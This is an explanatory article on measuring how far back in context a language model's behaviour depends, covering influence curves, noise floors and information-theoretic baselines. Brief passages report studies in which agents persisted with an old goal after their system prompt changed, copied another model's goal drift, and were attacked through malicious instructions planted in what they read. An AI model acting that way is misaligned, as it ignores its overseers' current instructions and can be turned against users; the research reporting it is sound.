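# How Far Back in Context a Model's Behaviour Depends, and How to Measure It

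## What it means for a model to depend on earlier context

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given the text so far. That text is called the context, and it can include instructions, conversation, documents, tool results and the model's own earlier output. The largest contexts now run to a million tokens (word-sized pieces of text), enough for several novels, but the model's behaviour at any moment may depend on only a small part of that. Researchers can measure how far back this dependence goes, mostly by changing or removing earlier text and seeing how the output changes.

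The question has become practical because of agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. For example, a user might tell an agent at step 1 that it must never spend more than $5,000 in total on laboratory equipment. At step 500, having spent $4,700, the agent is choosing between a $250 lens and a $600 lens. Buying the cheaper lens wouldn't show that its choice depends on the user's instruction, because an agent with no budget might do the same. Testing for dependence requires changing the instruction at step 1, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the choice at step 500 changes.

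### Tokens, layers and activations

A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand" as three separate tokens. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a dictionary of 128 thousand of them, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025). At each point the model assigns every token in its dictionary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these separate predictions:

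$$p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Each of these probabilities is conditional on all the earlier tokens, but the early ones need not affect it. The older n-gram models used only the preceding n−1 tokens, so their design set a known limit on how far back their predictions could depend. For a neural network, that distance has to be measured.

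The network processes text through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in many of these experiments, has 12 layers, and each computes a list of 768 numbers, called an activation, at every token position. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, and the model turns the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities. Training sets the network's parameters, and ordinary use does not change them. Any information the purchasing agent has about its budget at step 500 must therefore come through the context.

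### Attention and recurrence

Nearly all current large models are transformers or close relatives, and the distinctive part of a transformer layer is attention. To compute the activation at the current token, attention scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum of the information stored at those positions. This stored information, called the key-value cache, grows with every token. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, compares how many sequential operations different designs need to connect two positions. The number is constant for an attention layer but grows with the length of the text for a recurrent layer.

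If each of the agent's steps adds 400 tokens, the budget is about 200,000 tokens back by step 500. A single attention layer can still read it directly.

A recurrent network has no such store, only a state, which is a block of numbers of fixed size. At each token it computes a new state from the old one and that token, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, and does not keep the token itself. Anything it retains about the budget has to survive some 200,000 updates while later information competes for the same space. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the state in one current design is about 128 by 128 numbers per head (a layer runs several heads in parallel), whatever the length of the text. Each head has room for roughly 128 associations, which is few for a long log. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which recurrent models failed to copy sequences holding more information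 than their state could.

Many recent models combine full attention with recurrent layers, often using three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer, to reduce computation. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) explains that attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent layer's grows in proportion to it, and reports that these hybrids often match all-attention models despite having few attention layers. Of the 101 model architectures Raschka counts in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 15 pair attention with linear-attention layers (a form of recurrence), 7 use other recurrent designs, and 27 mix full attention with layers that can attend only to a limited stretch of text. One model on the list has no attention at all. The textbook statement that a transformer can read any earlier position is therefore true of only some layers in the mixed models,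 although distant text can still affect the output through their full-attention layers.

### Context window and reach

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can accept. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, gives a figure of up to one million for the company's recent Claude models. Reach describes how the model behaves within that capacity. It is the distance back in context beyond which changes no longer affect a stated output by more than a stated amount, so it depends on both the output and the amount. The same agent could have a reach of 200,000 tokens for whether it respects the budget and 300 for the phrasing of its next sentence, and either figure will shift if the researcher sets the threshold at a 1% change in probability instead of 10%.

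A model's reach can fall far short of what its design allows. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, gave an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, more and more of the preceding text and found that its predictions barely improved beyond about 200 tokens. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, found a steep decline in GPT-2, a transformer, which doesn't have an LSTM's fixed-size state. Before training, GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to words at every distance. After training, a word's influence on the activations fell sharply with distance. The architecture was the same, so the decline must have come from what the model learned. These models are small and old, and neither result gives a figure for a 2026 agent's reach, but they show that one can't determine a model's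 reach from its specification.

For an agent, the budget sentence may no longer be in the context at step 500. Anthropic's interface drops a model's earlier reasoning from the context at later turns, and for long runs the company recommends compaction, which replaces the accumulated text with a shorter summary. If the summary omits the $5,000, the original sentence can no longer affect the agent unless the figure survives in a file that the agent rereads. If the summary includes it, or if the agent wrote "$300 left" in a note at step 480, the sentence still affects the agent indirectly. This relayed effect passes through text or actions that the model itself produced, while the direct effect is what remains when a researcher holds fixed everything written in between. The relayed effect may well be larger for agents, because they write much of their own context.

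### Four questions that look alike

Someone who asks whether the agent "still remembers" its budget could mean at least four things.

They might mean that the earlier material improves prediction. A researcher can test this by measuring the loss on an existing text with and without its older part, as Khandelwal and colleagues did. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a related test. They collected passages of up to 7,000 tokens that a model could continue correctly, and looked for the shortest recent stretch from which it still predicted the right next token with confidence. The last 96 tokens were enough for 75–80% of the passages. Most tokens in ordinary text are similarly easy to predict from recent context. An average over such tokens is nearly useless for the purchasing agent, because deleting the budget might barely affect the overall loss on step 500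 but change the one token that decides between the lenses.

A researcher can also test whether changing the material alters the response. This requires no correct answer, because the test compares one output with another. For example, the researcher can replace $5,000 with $50,000 and check whether the probability of buying the expensive lens rises by more than it varies between two runs with identical contexts. In a similar test, Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much recent text a model needs before its whole set of next-token probabilities comes close to the set it gives with the full context. The model needed more text for this than to get the single right token. Older text can evidently shift a model's output without making its top guess more accurate, and some of those shifts will make the output worse.

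Another approach is to record the model's activations along the run and correlate them with earlier ones, to see whether its internal state stays similar over time. This is convenient because it doesn't require changing the context, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of dependence. Activations at step 500 may resemble those at step 400 simply because the agent is still reading price lists. A persistent pattern inside the network also need not affect the output. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, chose to measure outputs partly because a model's internal units may or may not contribute directly to its behaviour.

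Finally, one can test whether the model can find the earlier material when asked, for example by stopping an agent at step 500 and asking what its budget is. A right answer shows that the information is available, but not that the agent is acting on it. The best evidence for this distinction is an experiment by Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave two small hybrid models a context, such as an instruction to answer only in French, then kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state, discarded the other, and asked a new question. With only the attention cache, the models could name French as the required language but answered ordinary English questions in English, following the language instruction about 1% of the time. With only the recurrent state, they kept 70–80% of their normal compliance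 but could not look up a single value from a small dictionary in the context. They also tended to report that "sleep" had been on a list that contained only related words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream".

Removing half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could itself cause the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore ran a second version that paired the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, both intact. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its fact from the first context and its language from the second, which is hard to explain as the result of damage. The tasks were short and artificial, though, and a pure transformer has no recurrent state to carry an instruction, so the mechanism may not exist there. Still, the result shows that recall and compliance can be completely separate within one model, so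 checking whether an agent keeps to its budget requires testing what it spends.

### Why reach matters

A user who sets a budget for an agent expects it to follow that budget at step 500 as it did at step 2. If the instruction's influence fades while recent messages and tool results keep theirs, the agent can drift, meaning that its behaviour moves away from its goal even though nobody changed the goal. Developers who knew how long an instruction keeps its influence would have some basis for deciding how often to repeat it, and evaluators would know whether a 50-step test that shows no drift predicts behaviour at step 500.

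Depending on more of the earlier context is not always better, because that context includes the agent's own mistakes. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had a range of models take over a simulated stock-trading run from a weaker model that had already strayed from its goal. Several models that had kept to the goal when working alone copied the weaker model's drift. In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, after 15 steps, and two of the models kept pursuing the old goal. The record of each model's own contrary behaviour lay between the new instruction and its next decision.

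Menon and colleagues also worry about agents that resist drift well. They argue that agents currently struggle to hold any goal over a long context, which limits the harm from deceptive or manipulative goals. An agent that resisted drift could pursue an unwanted goal for as long as a wanted one, and might be harder to correct. A developer would want a long reach for the user's standing instructions and a short one for a wrong assumption the agent made at step 40. A single figure for "the model's reach" cannot express that difference, which is one reason to tie every measurement to a particular piece of earlier material and a particular output.

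### Two lines of research

The methods come from two research traditions that developed separately, one in computational linguistics and the other in the neuroscience of timescales. Computational linguists study how much context language models use, and many of their methods come from Khandelwal and colleagues, who cut, shuffled and replaced earlier words. In neuroscience, Cavanagh, Hunt and Kennerley (2020), in *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations*, review experiments in which people heard stories with the words or paragraphs out of order, which show how much past speech each brain area's response depends on. They also review recordings from monkeys that show how long a neuron's activity stays correlated with itself. They give the example of a journey, in which the destination governs behaviour for many minutes, each sequence of actions for seconds and each muscle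 movement for milliseconds. An agent that has to keep to a budget while filling in a web form also has to act on several timescales. Researchers have since applied the neuroscientists' approach to language models. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) used it on the individual units of LSTMs, and Skrill and Norman-Haignere used it on transformers. Liu and Ding then gave the same prediction test to language models and 100 human volunteers, and found that both relied mainly on the words of the current sentence.

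## Choosing what to measure and how to report it

Before measuring reach, a researcher has to decide which output to watch, how to count distance, and how small a change to ignore. These choices can double the measured reach of a single model. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) gave the speech model HuBERT longer and longer windows of a recording around the moment of interest. A simple classifier that identified speech sounds from the model's activations stopped improving once the window reached 2 seconds, but the activations themselves kept changing until about 4 seconds.

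### The output

Next-token loss is the easiest output to measure because any text supplies the right answers, but it can hide dependence on early context. If changing an early paragraph makes half of the later tokens easier to predict and the other half harder by the same amount, the average loss stays the same even though every prediction has changed.

Changes can't cancel in this way if the researcher compares the two sets of next-token probabilities directly. Two common measures are total variation (TV) and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

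$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)| \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here p is the model's distribution with the original context and q its distribution with the altered one. When a small difference between p and q halves, TV also halves, but KL falls to about a quarter. Kim (2026), in *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*, measured both while cutting off older text. For one small model tested on novels, Kim's results imply that halving the TV takes nearly five times as much context, while halving the KL takes a little over twice as much. A claim that some window "gets within 1%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the 1% refers to.

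The choice of threshold also affects the result. Vakilian and colleagues found that most passages needed only a short stretch of recent text if the probabilities could differ fairly widely from those with the full context. When they halved the permitted difference, the required lengths were spread much more evenly. In shorter documents, many passages then needed either very little text or nearly all of it, so an average would describe few of them.

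Activations are available at every layer, but their units are arbitrary, so researchers often divide the change in an activation by the change at the altered word. The result is a proportion, which can't be compared with a change in probability.

For an agent, the most relevant output is usually an action. If the developer's interface exposes token probabilities, a researcher can use them to find how likely the purchasing agent is to choose the $600 lens. This doesn't work if the agent reasons before it acts, because the choice then depends on the reasoning it writes. The researcher instead has to repeat the decision many times and count how often the agent chooses the lens. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 decisions with each version of the budget, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power.

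Users care most about final task success, but it is a coarse measure. Kim hid a number in a long text and asked a model for it while limiting how much recent text the model could read. Accuracy stayed near zero until this window included the number, then rose sharply. The window length at which accuracy rose reflects where Kim put the number, so it is of little use for measuring how the influence of earlier text fades with distance.

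### The unit of distance

Tokens are the obvious unit of distance within one model, but words are better for comparing models, because different models split text into tokens differently. Neither unit captures the structure of the text, which also affects influence. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that in the later layers of GPT-2, a word's influence drops at the end of its sentence by more than distance alone would explain, so a word ten words back tends to have more influence if it is in the same sentence than if it is in the previous one.

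For conversations and agents, turns or steps are often a more natural unit of distance than tokens. The two measures can diverge, because one step may add 50 tokens and another a 30,000-token price list. A researcher can separate their effects by inserting one long document in some runs and many short steps in others, then checking which changes the original instruction's influence more.

Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, measure distance by counting links between events in the agent's log. They link each event to the next, and also link two events when the log shows that one read what the other wrote or used an identifier that the other returned. The "influence distance" between two events is the fewest links that connect them. If the purchasing agent copies its budget into a file at step 2 and opens the file at step 499, then steps 1 and 500 are 499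 steps apart but only three links apart. Across 454 pairs of events from long runs, the median distance was 23 steps in order of execution and 12 links by the shortest route.

Influence distance doesn't measure influence, because a link shows only that the agent opened the file, not that the contents affected what it did next. Each of the 454 pairs consisted of a malicious instruction planted in something the agent read and a sensitive action, such as sending an email. In the two models where these attacks succeeded often enough to analyse, Hossain and Haldar found no clear evidence that a bigger shortcut made an attack more likely to succeed, after accounting for the number of steps, the model and the type of attack. The figure also depends on what counts as a link. When they stopped linking tool calls to their results, the median rose from 12 to 16.5. The measure is still useful for deciding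 what to test, since a researcher using it would know to test the budget file as well as the user's original message.

### The influence curve

An influence curve plots the size of the change in a model's response against the distance to the altered material. Skrill and Norman-Haignere swapped one word at a time and averaged the absolute change in each activation at every later position. They then divided by the change at the swapped word itself, so the curve starts at 1.

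The simplest shape is an exponential, $e^{-bd}$, where d is the distance and b sets the speed of decline, so influence falls by the same fraction with every additional word. Under a power law, $(d+1)^{-a}$, influence falls by the same fraction each time the distance roughly doubles. With a = 0.5, it drops by about 29% both between 100 and 200 words and between 10,000 and 20,000.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that a mixture of the two fitted GPT-2 and LLaMA best:

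$$I(d) = c\,(d+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-bd}$$

The parameter c is the power law's share of the influence at distance zero. As an illustration, the table compares the curve for c = 0.27, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7 with a pure exponential that reaches one half at the same distance. These values are close to medians in GPT-2, but they come from different layers, so the curve doesn't describe any real layer.

| Influence | Mixture | Pure exponential |
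|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | by 2 words | by 2 words |
| Below 10% | by 8 words | by 4 words |
| Below 5% | by 29 words | by 6 words |
| Down to 1% | at 728 words | at about 8 words |

After about ten words, the exponential part of the mixture has almost disappeared, and nearly all the remaining influence comes from the power law. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% then multiplies the reach by 25. Reporting only the half-distance would make the two curves look identical.

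### When one timescale misleads

An exponential has a natural timescale, 1/b, and its total influence over all distances is finite. In the example, the exponential part adds up to about 1.45. A power law has a finite total only if a is greater than 1. With a = 0.5, the total for the power-law part grows without limit, from about 5 over the first 100 words to about 17 over the first 1,000 and about 540 over the first million.

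Any summary that relies on the total therefore depends on how far back the researcher tested. In this example, the average distance, weighted by influence, is about 310 words if the test covers 1,000 words and about 3,300 if it covers 10,000. Neither number is a property of the model, so it is safer to publish the whole curve, or at least the distances at several thresholds.

An exponent of exactly 1 is the boundary case in which each tenfold stretch of the past (10 to 100 words back, 100 to 1,000, and so on) contributes the same amount. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used language models to measure how much the order of earlier words helps prediction. Measured in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, the average exponent across ten collections of text and speech was 1.04. Measured in log-probability, it was 1.18 on the same data. Each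 further tenfold stretch therefore contributes about 9% less than the one before when measured in perplexity, and about a third less in log-probability, so the choice of scale affects how evenly the influence appears to be spread.

Exponents also depend on the intervention. Swapping a word measures the influence of that word, whereas cutting off everything beyond some distance measures the combined influence of all the older text. If the effects of separate words added up, a per-word exponent of 1.5 would produce an exponent of 0.5 for cutting. Kim's TV exponent of 0.44 for novels comes from cutting, so it describes a quite different decline from the 0.5 in the earlier example, even though the two numbers are close.

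No experiment can establish a reach longer than the distance it tests, and results near that limit can be artefacts. In an early test, Kim used passages of 4,200 tokens and kept the last 4,096. That removed only 104 tokens, so the output barely changed and influence seemed to collapse at long range. With passages of 16,500 tokens, the collapse disappeared, and influence declined smoothly up to the longest window tested, 8,192 tokens. If influence is still above the threshold at that distance, the result to report is "more than 8,192 tokens".

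### The noise floor

Two runs with identical contexts can produce different outputs. This difference is the noise floor, and an effect counts as influence only if it exceeds it. Some of the noise is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the outputs can still differ. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch.

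Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities change when the same questions are run alongside different sets of other questions. In all four models they tested, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. A change of budget is therefore easiest to see when the decision between two lenses is close, but the noise is also greatest then. Activations may be less affected when the model only reads a fixed text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that changing the batch size leaves activations over the prompt largely unchanged.

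Small differences grow once the model starts writing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) records the position at which two outputs first differ. After that position the two runs have different contexts, so comparing them token by token is no longer informative. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens. They ran each agent on the whole benchmark ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

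A difference of a few points between runs can easily pass for a real effect. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a medical system with four agents, only one of which can change the ranking of possible diagnoses. Removing any of the others cannot affect the ranking, yet accuracy moved by up to 2.4 points when Chen removed one and reran the system. If Chen had deleted an old instruction instead, the same change might have looked like evidence that the instruction mattered.

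When another model grades the agent's work, the grading itself adds noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), success rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points when the researchers repeated entire runs, and 0.8 to 0.95 points when they only regraded the same runs.

Noise particularly affects curves built from absolute differences, because absolute differences can't average out to zero. If unchanged runs differ by 1% of the effect at distance zero, the measured curve will level off at about 1%, and the model's behaviour will appear to depend on context no matter how far back it is. Plotting this noise floor on the same axes shows where the curve stops being informative.

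### Resampling by document or run

Tokens from the same document share a topic and an author, so 10,000 tokens from 20 documents are closer to 20 independent observations than to 10,000. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over whole documents. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement, recalculates the curve, repeats this many times and reports the spread. Barenholtz resampled each collection 2,000 times. For 60 English talks, the 95% interval for the exponent ran from 0.87 to 1.11, but for 12 Turkish talks it ran from 0.37 to 1.02, which is too wide to give much information about the curve's shape.

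When an intervention is random, its results also need to be averaged over repeated runs. Barenholtz's method, for example, compares the real text with a scrambled copy. For French talks, a single scramble gave an exponent of 1.43, while the average over 20 scrambles gave 1.16.

For agents, the independent unit is the whole run, because one early accident can affect every later step. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents trade in a simulated marketplace, found that 35% of the variation in final net worth came from differences between repeated runs of the same model. The average of five runs had a reliability of 0.89, meaning that 89% of the variance in those averages reflected real differences between models. Reliability was 0.94 for ten runs, and these figures imply only about 0.63 for a single run.

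### Telling an exponential from a power law

The power law and the exponential differ most at long distances, where influence is small. An ordinary least-squares fit gives those distances little weight, because the largest errors occur at short distances. Kim fitted the logarithm of the influence, so that an error of 20% counts equally at any distance. On novels, the power law's typical error on this scale was 0.14, against 0.31 for the exponential. Extrapolation is a harder test, because a curve fitted at short distances has to predict the influence at longer ones. On this test, the power law did better by about a factor of ten.

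Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative values, and noise can push a weak effect below zero. A researcher who drops those points keeps only the ones that noise pushed upward, which makes the tail look longer. Barenholtz avoided this problem because the averaged influence was positive at every distance used in the language fits.

A curve with more parameters will usually fit better even when it is wrong. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each parameter to correct for this, and the curve with the lowest score is preferred. Barenholtz compared five shapes using a version of AIC for small samples, and the power law scored better than the exponential in all ten collections. The margin was above 9 in eight of them, but only 0.3 for conversational English, which is no real evidence. Each fit also used just seven points. Kim found that a stretched exponential, whose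 proportional decline slows with distance, fitted slightly better than a power law within the measured range. Kim concluded only that influence falls more slowly than an exponential, and most data of this kind can't support a stronger claim.

The range of distances also affects the fit. Barenholtz left out distances below 10 tokens, where the scrambled comparison is unstable, and including one more point at about 6 tokens lowered the average exponent from 1.04 to 0.89. Barenholtz explains that the best-known test for power laws, by Clauset and colleagues, doesn't apply because it tests whether a sample of values, such as city sizes, comes from a power-law distribution, whereas an influence curve records a response at distances the researcher chose.

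### What a report of reach must state

A report of reach has to give the output, the intervention, the unit of distance, the threshold, the text and the uncertainty. With invented figures, a report on the purchasing agent might read as follows:

> In simulated purchasing logs, we changed the budget in the user's first message from $5,000 to $50,000 and held all later text fixed. At a distance of 499 steps, this raised the probability of ordering the $600 lens by 12 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 17, resampling 60 runs). Unchanged runs differed by 2 points. The effect exceeded our 5-point threshold at every distance tested, from 10 to 499 steps of about 400 tokens each, so the reach is at least 499 steps.

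The phrase "held all later text fixed" identifies this as a direct effect, which excludes any influence the budget had through the agent's notes. The description of the logs matters because reach varies with the kind of text. In all four models Kim compared, the influence of older text faded more slowly in code than in novels, so a reach measured on one may not hold for the other.

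## How far dependence reaches in the text itself

A short measured reach may be due to the test text rather than the model. Suppose a text is a random sequence of As and Bs in which each letter has a 90% chance of repeating the one before. Once the last letter is known, the earlier ones don't help predict the next. A model that had learned this sequence perfectly would have a reach of one token, even if it could accept a million, and the same model might have a reach of thousands of tokens on a novel. Before attributing a short reach to the model, a researcher needs to know how far back the text contains information that helps predict the next token. Three quantities help to answer this, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same text.

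### Mutual information between two tokens

The mutual information between tokens at a distance d is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other:

$$I(d)=\sum_{a,b}P_d(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P_d(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here P(a) is the frequency of token a, and $P_d(a,b)$ is the frequency with which b appears exactly d places after a. If the two tokens are independent, the ratio is 1 and the mutual information is zero. A researcher can estimate mutual information by counting pairs, without a language model.

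In the A/B sequence, the letter flips with probability 0.1 at each step. Two letters d places apart match with probability $(1+0.8^d)/2$, which is 90% for neighbours and about 55% at a distance of 10. The mutual information is 0.53 bits at distance 1, 0.008 at distance 10 and 0.0001 at distance 20. At long distances, each extra step multiplies it by 0.64 (the square of 0.8), so it decays exponentially.

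Mutual information between pairs of letters can overstate or understate how much context a model needs. The 0.008 bits at distance 10 overstate it, because the older letter predicts the current one only by predicting the nine in between, and it adds nothing once the latest of those is known. Pairwise information understates it if, for example, a letter is A whenever two random earlier letters match and B whenever they differ. That letter shares no information with either of them alone, although the two together determine it.

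Estimates also run slightly too high, because chance coincidences in a finite text look like dependence. The problem is severe for tokens, since a vocabulary of 128 thousand allows some 16 billion pairs. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted characters instead. With 93 kinds of character and about a billion pairs at each distance, they could detect dependence of far less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

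### Why trees produce power laws

The A/B sequence is a Markov process, so what comes next depends only on the current state. Lin and Tegmark (2016) proved in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that mutual information in such a process decays exponentially or, in special cases, settles at a constant, but never follows a power law. The same holds when the state is hidden and the reader sees only symbols that depend on it. Defining the state as the last 1,000 symbols is not a practical way around this limit, because even with a four-letter alphabet the process would need more than $4^{1000}$ parameters.

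Lin and Tegmark showed that a hierarchical grammar can produce a power law. Their grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with several symbols drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the original, and repeats this for each new symbol, much as a sentence divides into phrases and phrases into words. Symbols far apart in the finished text can be close together in the tree of replacements, because the number of levels up to their common ancestor grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them.

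Suppose we apply the flipping rule from the first example to a tree instead of a chain. We start with one letter and, in each round, replace every letter with two copies of itself, each flipped with probability 0.1. Ten rounds give 1,024 letters. A letter in the first half and a letter in the second half are 512 places apart on average, but only 20 steps apart in the tree, ten up to the original letter and ten down. Their mutual information is 0.0001 bits, the same as for two letters 20 places apart in the chain. Doubling the distance adds about two steps and multiplies the mutual information by 0.41, so mutual information falls with distance as a power law with an exponent of about 1.3.

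Lin and Tegmark found roughly power-law decay in English and French text, a Bach partita and a human chromosome. Such a curve needn't reflect meaning, though. The long-range information in their French sample seemed to come mainly from poems, and in their Wikipedia sample from markup resembling HTML. In a large collection of web pages, Scheibner and colleagues measured an exponent of only 0.12 at long distances, so a tenfold increase in distance removes about a quarter of the mutual information. Wikipedia articles had less mutual information to begin with, and it seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

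### Conditional entropy and loss by position

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it:

$$H_n=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big]$$

For the A/B sequence, the conditional entropy is 1 bit with no context and 0.47 bits with one or more letters of context. This correctly shows that only the last letter helps. In general, if direct dependence in a text stops at some distance, the conditional entropy stops falling there too.

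Claude Shannon estimated the conditional entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter, and thought that it levelled off after about 100 characters. Language models can now predict the next letter instead, and a model's average loss gives an upper bound on the true conditional entropy.

The version of this measurement that needs the least compute plots a model's loss against position in the context, since a single pass over a text gives the loss at every position. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell roughly as a power law with position within contexts of 1,024 tokens. They suggested that power-law correlations in language might be the reason, but did not rule out the architecture or the training. The tokens at position 900 are also different from those at position 10 and may be easier to predict, so the lower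 loss may not come from the longer context. Measuring the loss on one fixed token while shortening the context before it avoids this problem.

Scheibner and colleagues extended the curve with four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, averaging over 30,000 web texts. Loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, and three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. On poetry, the curve appeared to level off, so the same model could seem to depend on more distant context in web pages than in poems. They could not tell whether the genres differ or the models had seen less poetry in training.

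Hierarchical structure may explain these curves as well. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) used randomly generated grammars, with additional modelling assumptions, to reproduce the fall in predictive entropy as context grows.

Conditional entropy doesn't show which earlier tokens matter. Scheibner and colleagues consider a text whose passages all reflect a hidden variable, such as a topic, that becomes a little clearer with each paragraph. Old text would then improve prediction even though no particular old sentence was needed. (They argue that this can't easily explain curves that never level off.) Similarly, a purchasing agent's loss might fall over 500 steps because the log gradually reveals what sort of laboratory is buying the equipment, and the fall wouldn't show whether the agent used the budget.

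### Shared information between blocks

The third quantity is the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text, X and Y. It is the total number of bits that knowing the first block saves in predicting the second:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

This includes dependence on combinations of tokens, which pairwise counts miss. It also isn't inflated by information that merely passes from neighbour to neighbour. In the A/B sequence, two adjacent blocks share 0.53 bits however long they are, because only the two letters at the boundary matter.

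Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, give a more extreme example, an endless text that repeats a single randomly chosen token. Mutual information between pairs of tokens stays at its maximum at every distance, which would suggest a lot of long-range structure, but two blocks never share more information than one token carries. They also constructed two families of number sequences with identical pairwise decay, in which the information shared between blocks grew as a power of the length in one family and only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

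To measure dependence in real text, Chen and colleagues had a language model compute the probability of the second block with and without the first. Without the first block, the model treats the second as the start of a document even if it begins in the middle of a sentence, so they corrected the probabilities of the first two tokens using counts. As a check, they compared each real pair of blocks with mismatched pairs from different texts. They used Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, on Wikipedia and on books published before 1919.

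Shared information grew as a power law over thousands of tokens. For blocks of unequal length, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, so doubling the length of the text raised the shared information by 50–80%. Chen and colleagues think the true exponents are higher, because even a strong model misses some of the information in distant text. Estimates from smaller or differently trained models showed less shared information at long range in the same books, a difference that must come from the models. A baseline for a text therefore needs the strongest model available, and may still be too low.

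From this growth they derive a condition on the size of a model's state. Anything the model uses from the first block when predicting the second has to pass through what it has stored in its key-value cache or recurrent state. With a vocabulary of M tokens,

$$I(X;Y)\;\le\; C\cdot(\text{size of state})+\log M$$

where C is a constant and the last term allows for the current token, which the model sees directly. As texts get longer, the left side grows as a power law, so the state has to grow at least as fast if the model is to capture everything. A transformer's cache grows in proportion to the text and always meets this condition. A recurrent network of fixed size eventually fails it. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a model uses what it has stored.

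The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular recurrent model fails, because that length depends on C. Extending the steepest fitted curve to a million tokens, far beyond the data, gives about 230,000 bits. A single 128-by-128 state can hold 262,000 bits at 16 bits per number, and a model has many such states, so storage alone would not be the obstacle. Experiments are needed to show how much of that space a network learns to use.

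Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models and Mamba models, which are recurrent, on 4,096-token passages from the old books. A GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and a Mamba with 130 million predicted about equally well early in a passage, but GPT-2 predicted better later on. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 predicted less well early on than a Mamba more than twice its size, but had caught up by the later positions. The recurrent models evidently fall behind long before they run out of storage, although these models were small, and larger ones might use their states better.

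### How training data limits reach

The statistics of text also affect how far back a model learns to use context, because it needs enough examples to detect a distant dependence. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict how fast loss falls as training data increases.

They start from two properties of the text. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the conditional entropy approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. In a training set of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. The model can therefore learn to use earlier tokens only out to the distance $n^*$ at which the real correlations sink to that level:

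$$n^{*}\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, most of its remaining excess loss comes from text further back. The excess is then proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, or

$$\text{excess loss}\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They measured γ from the loss of trained models at short context lengths, where the loss had nearly stopped improving with more data.

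| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT models) | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
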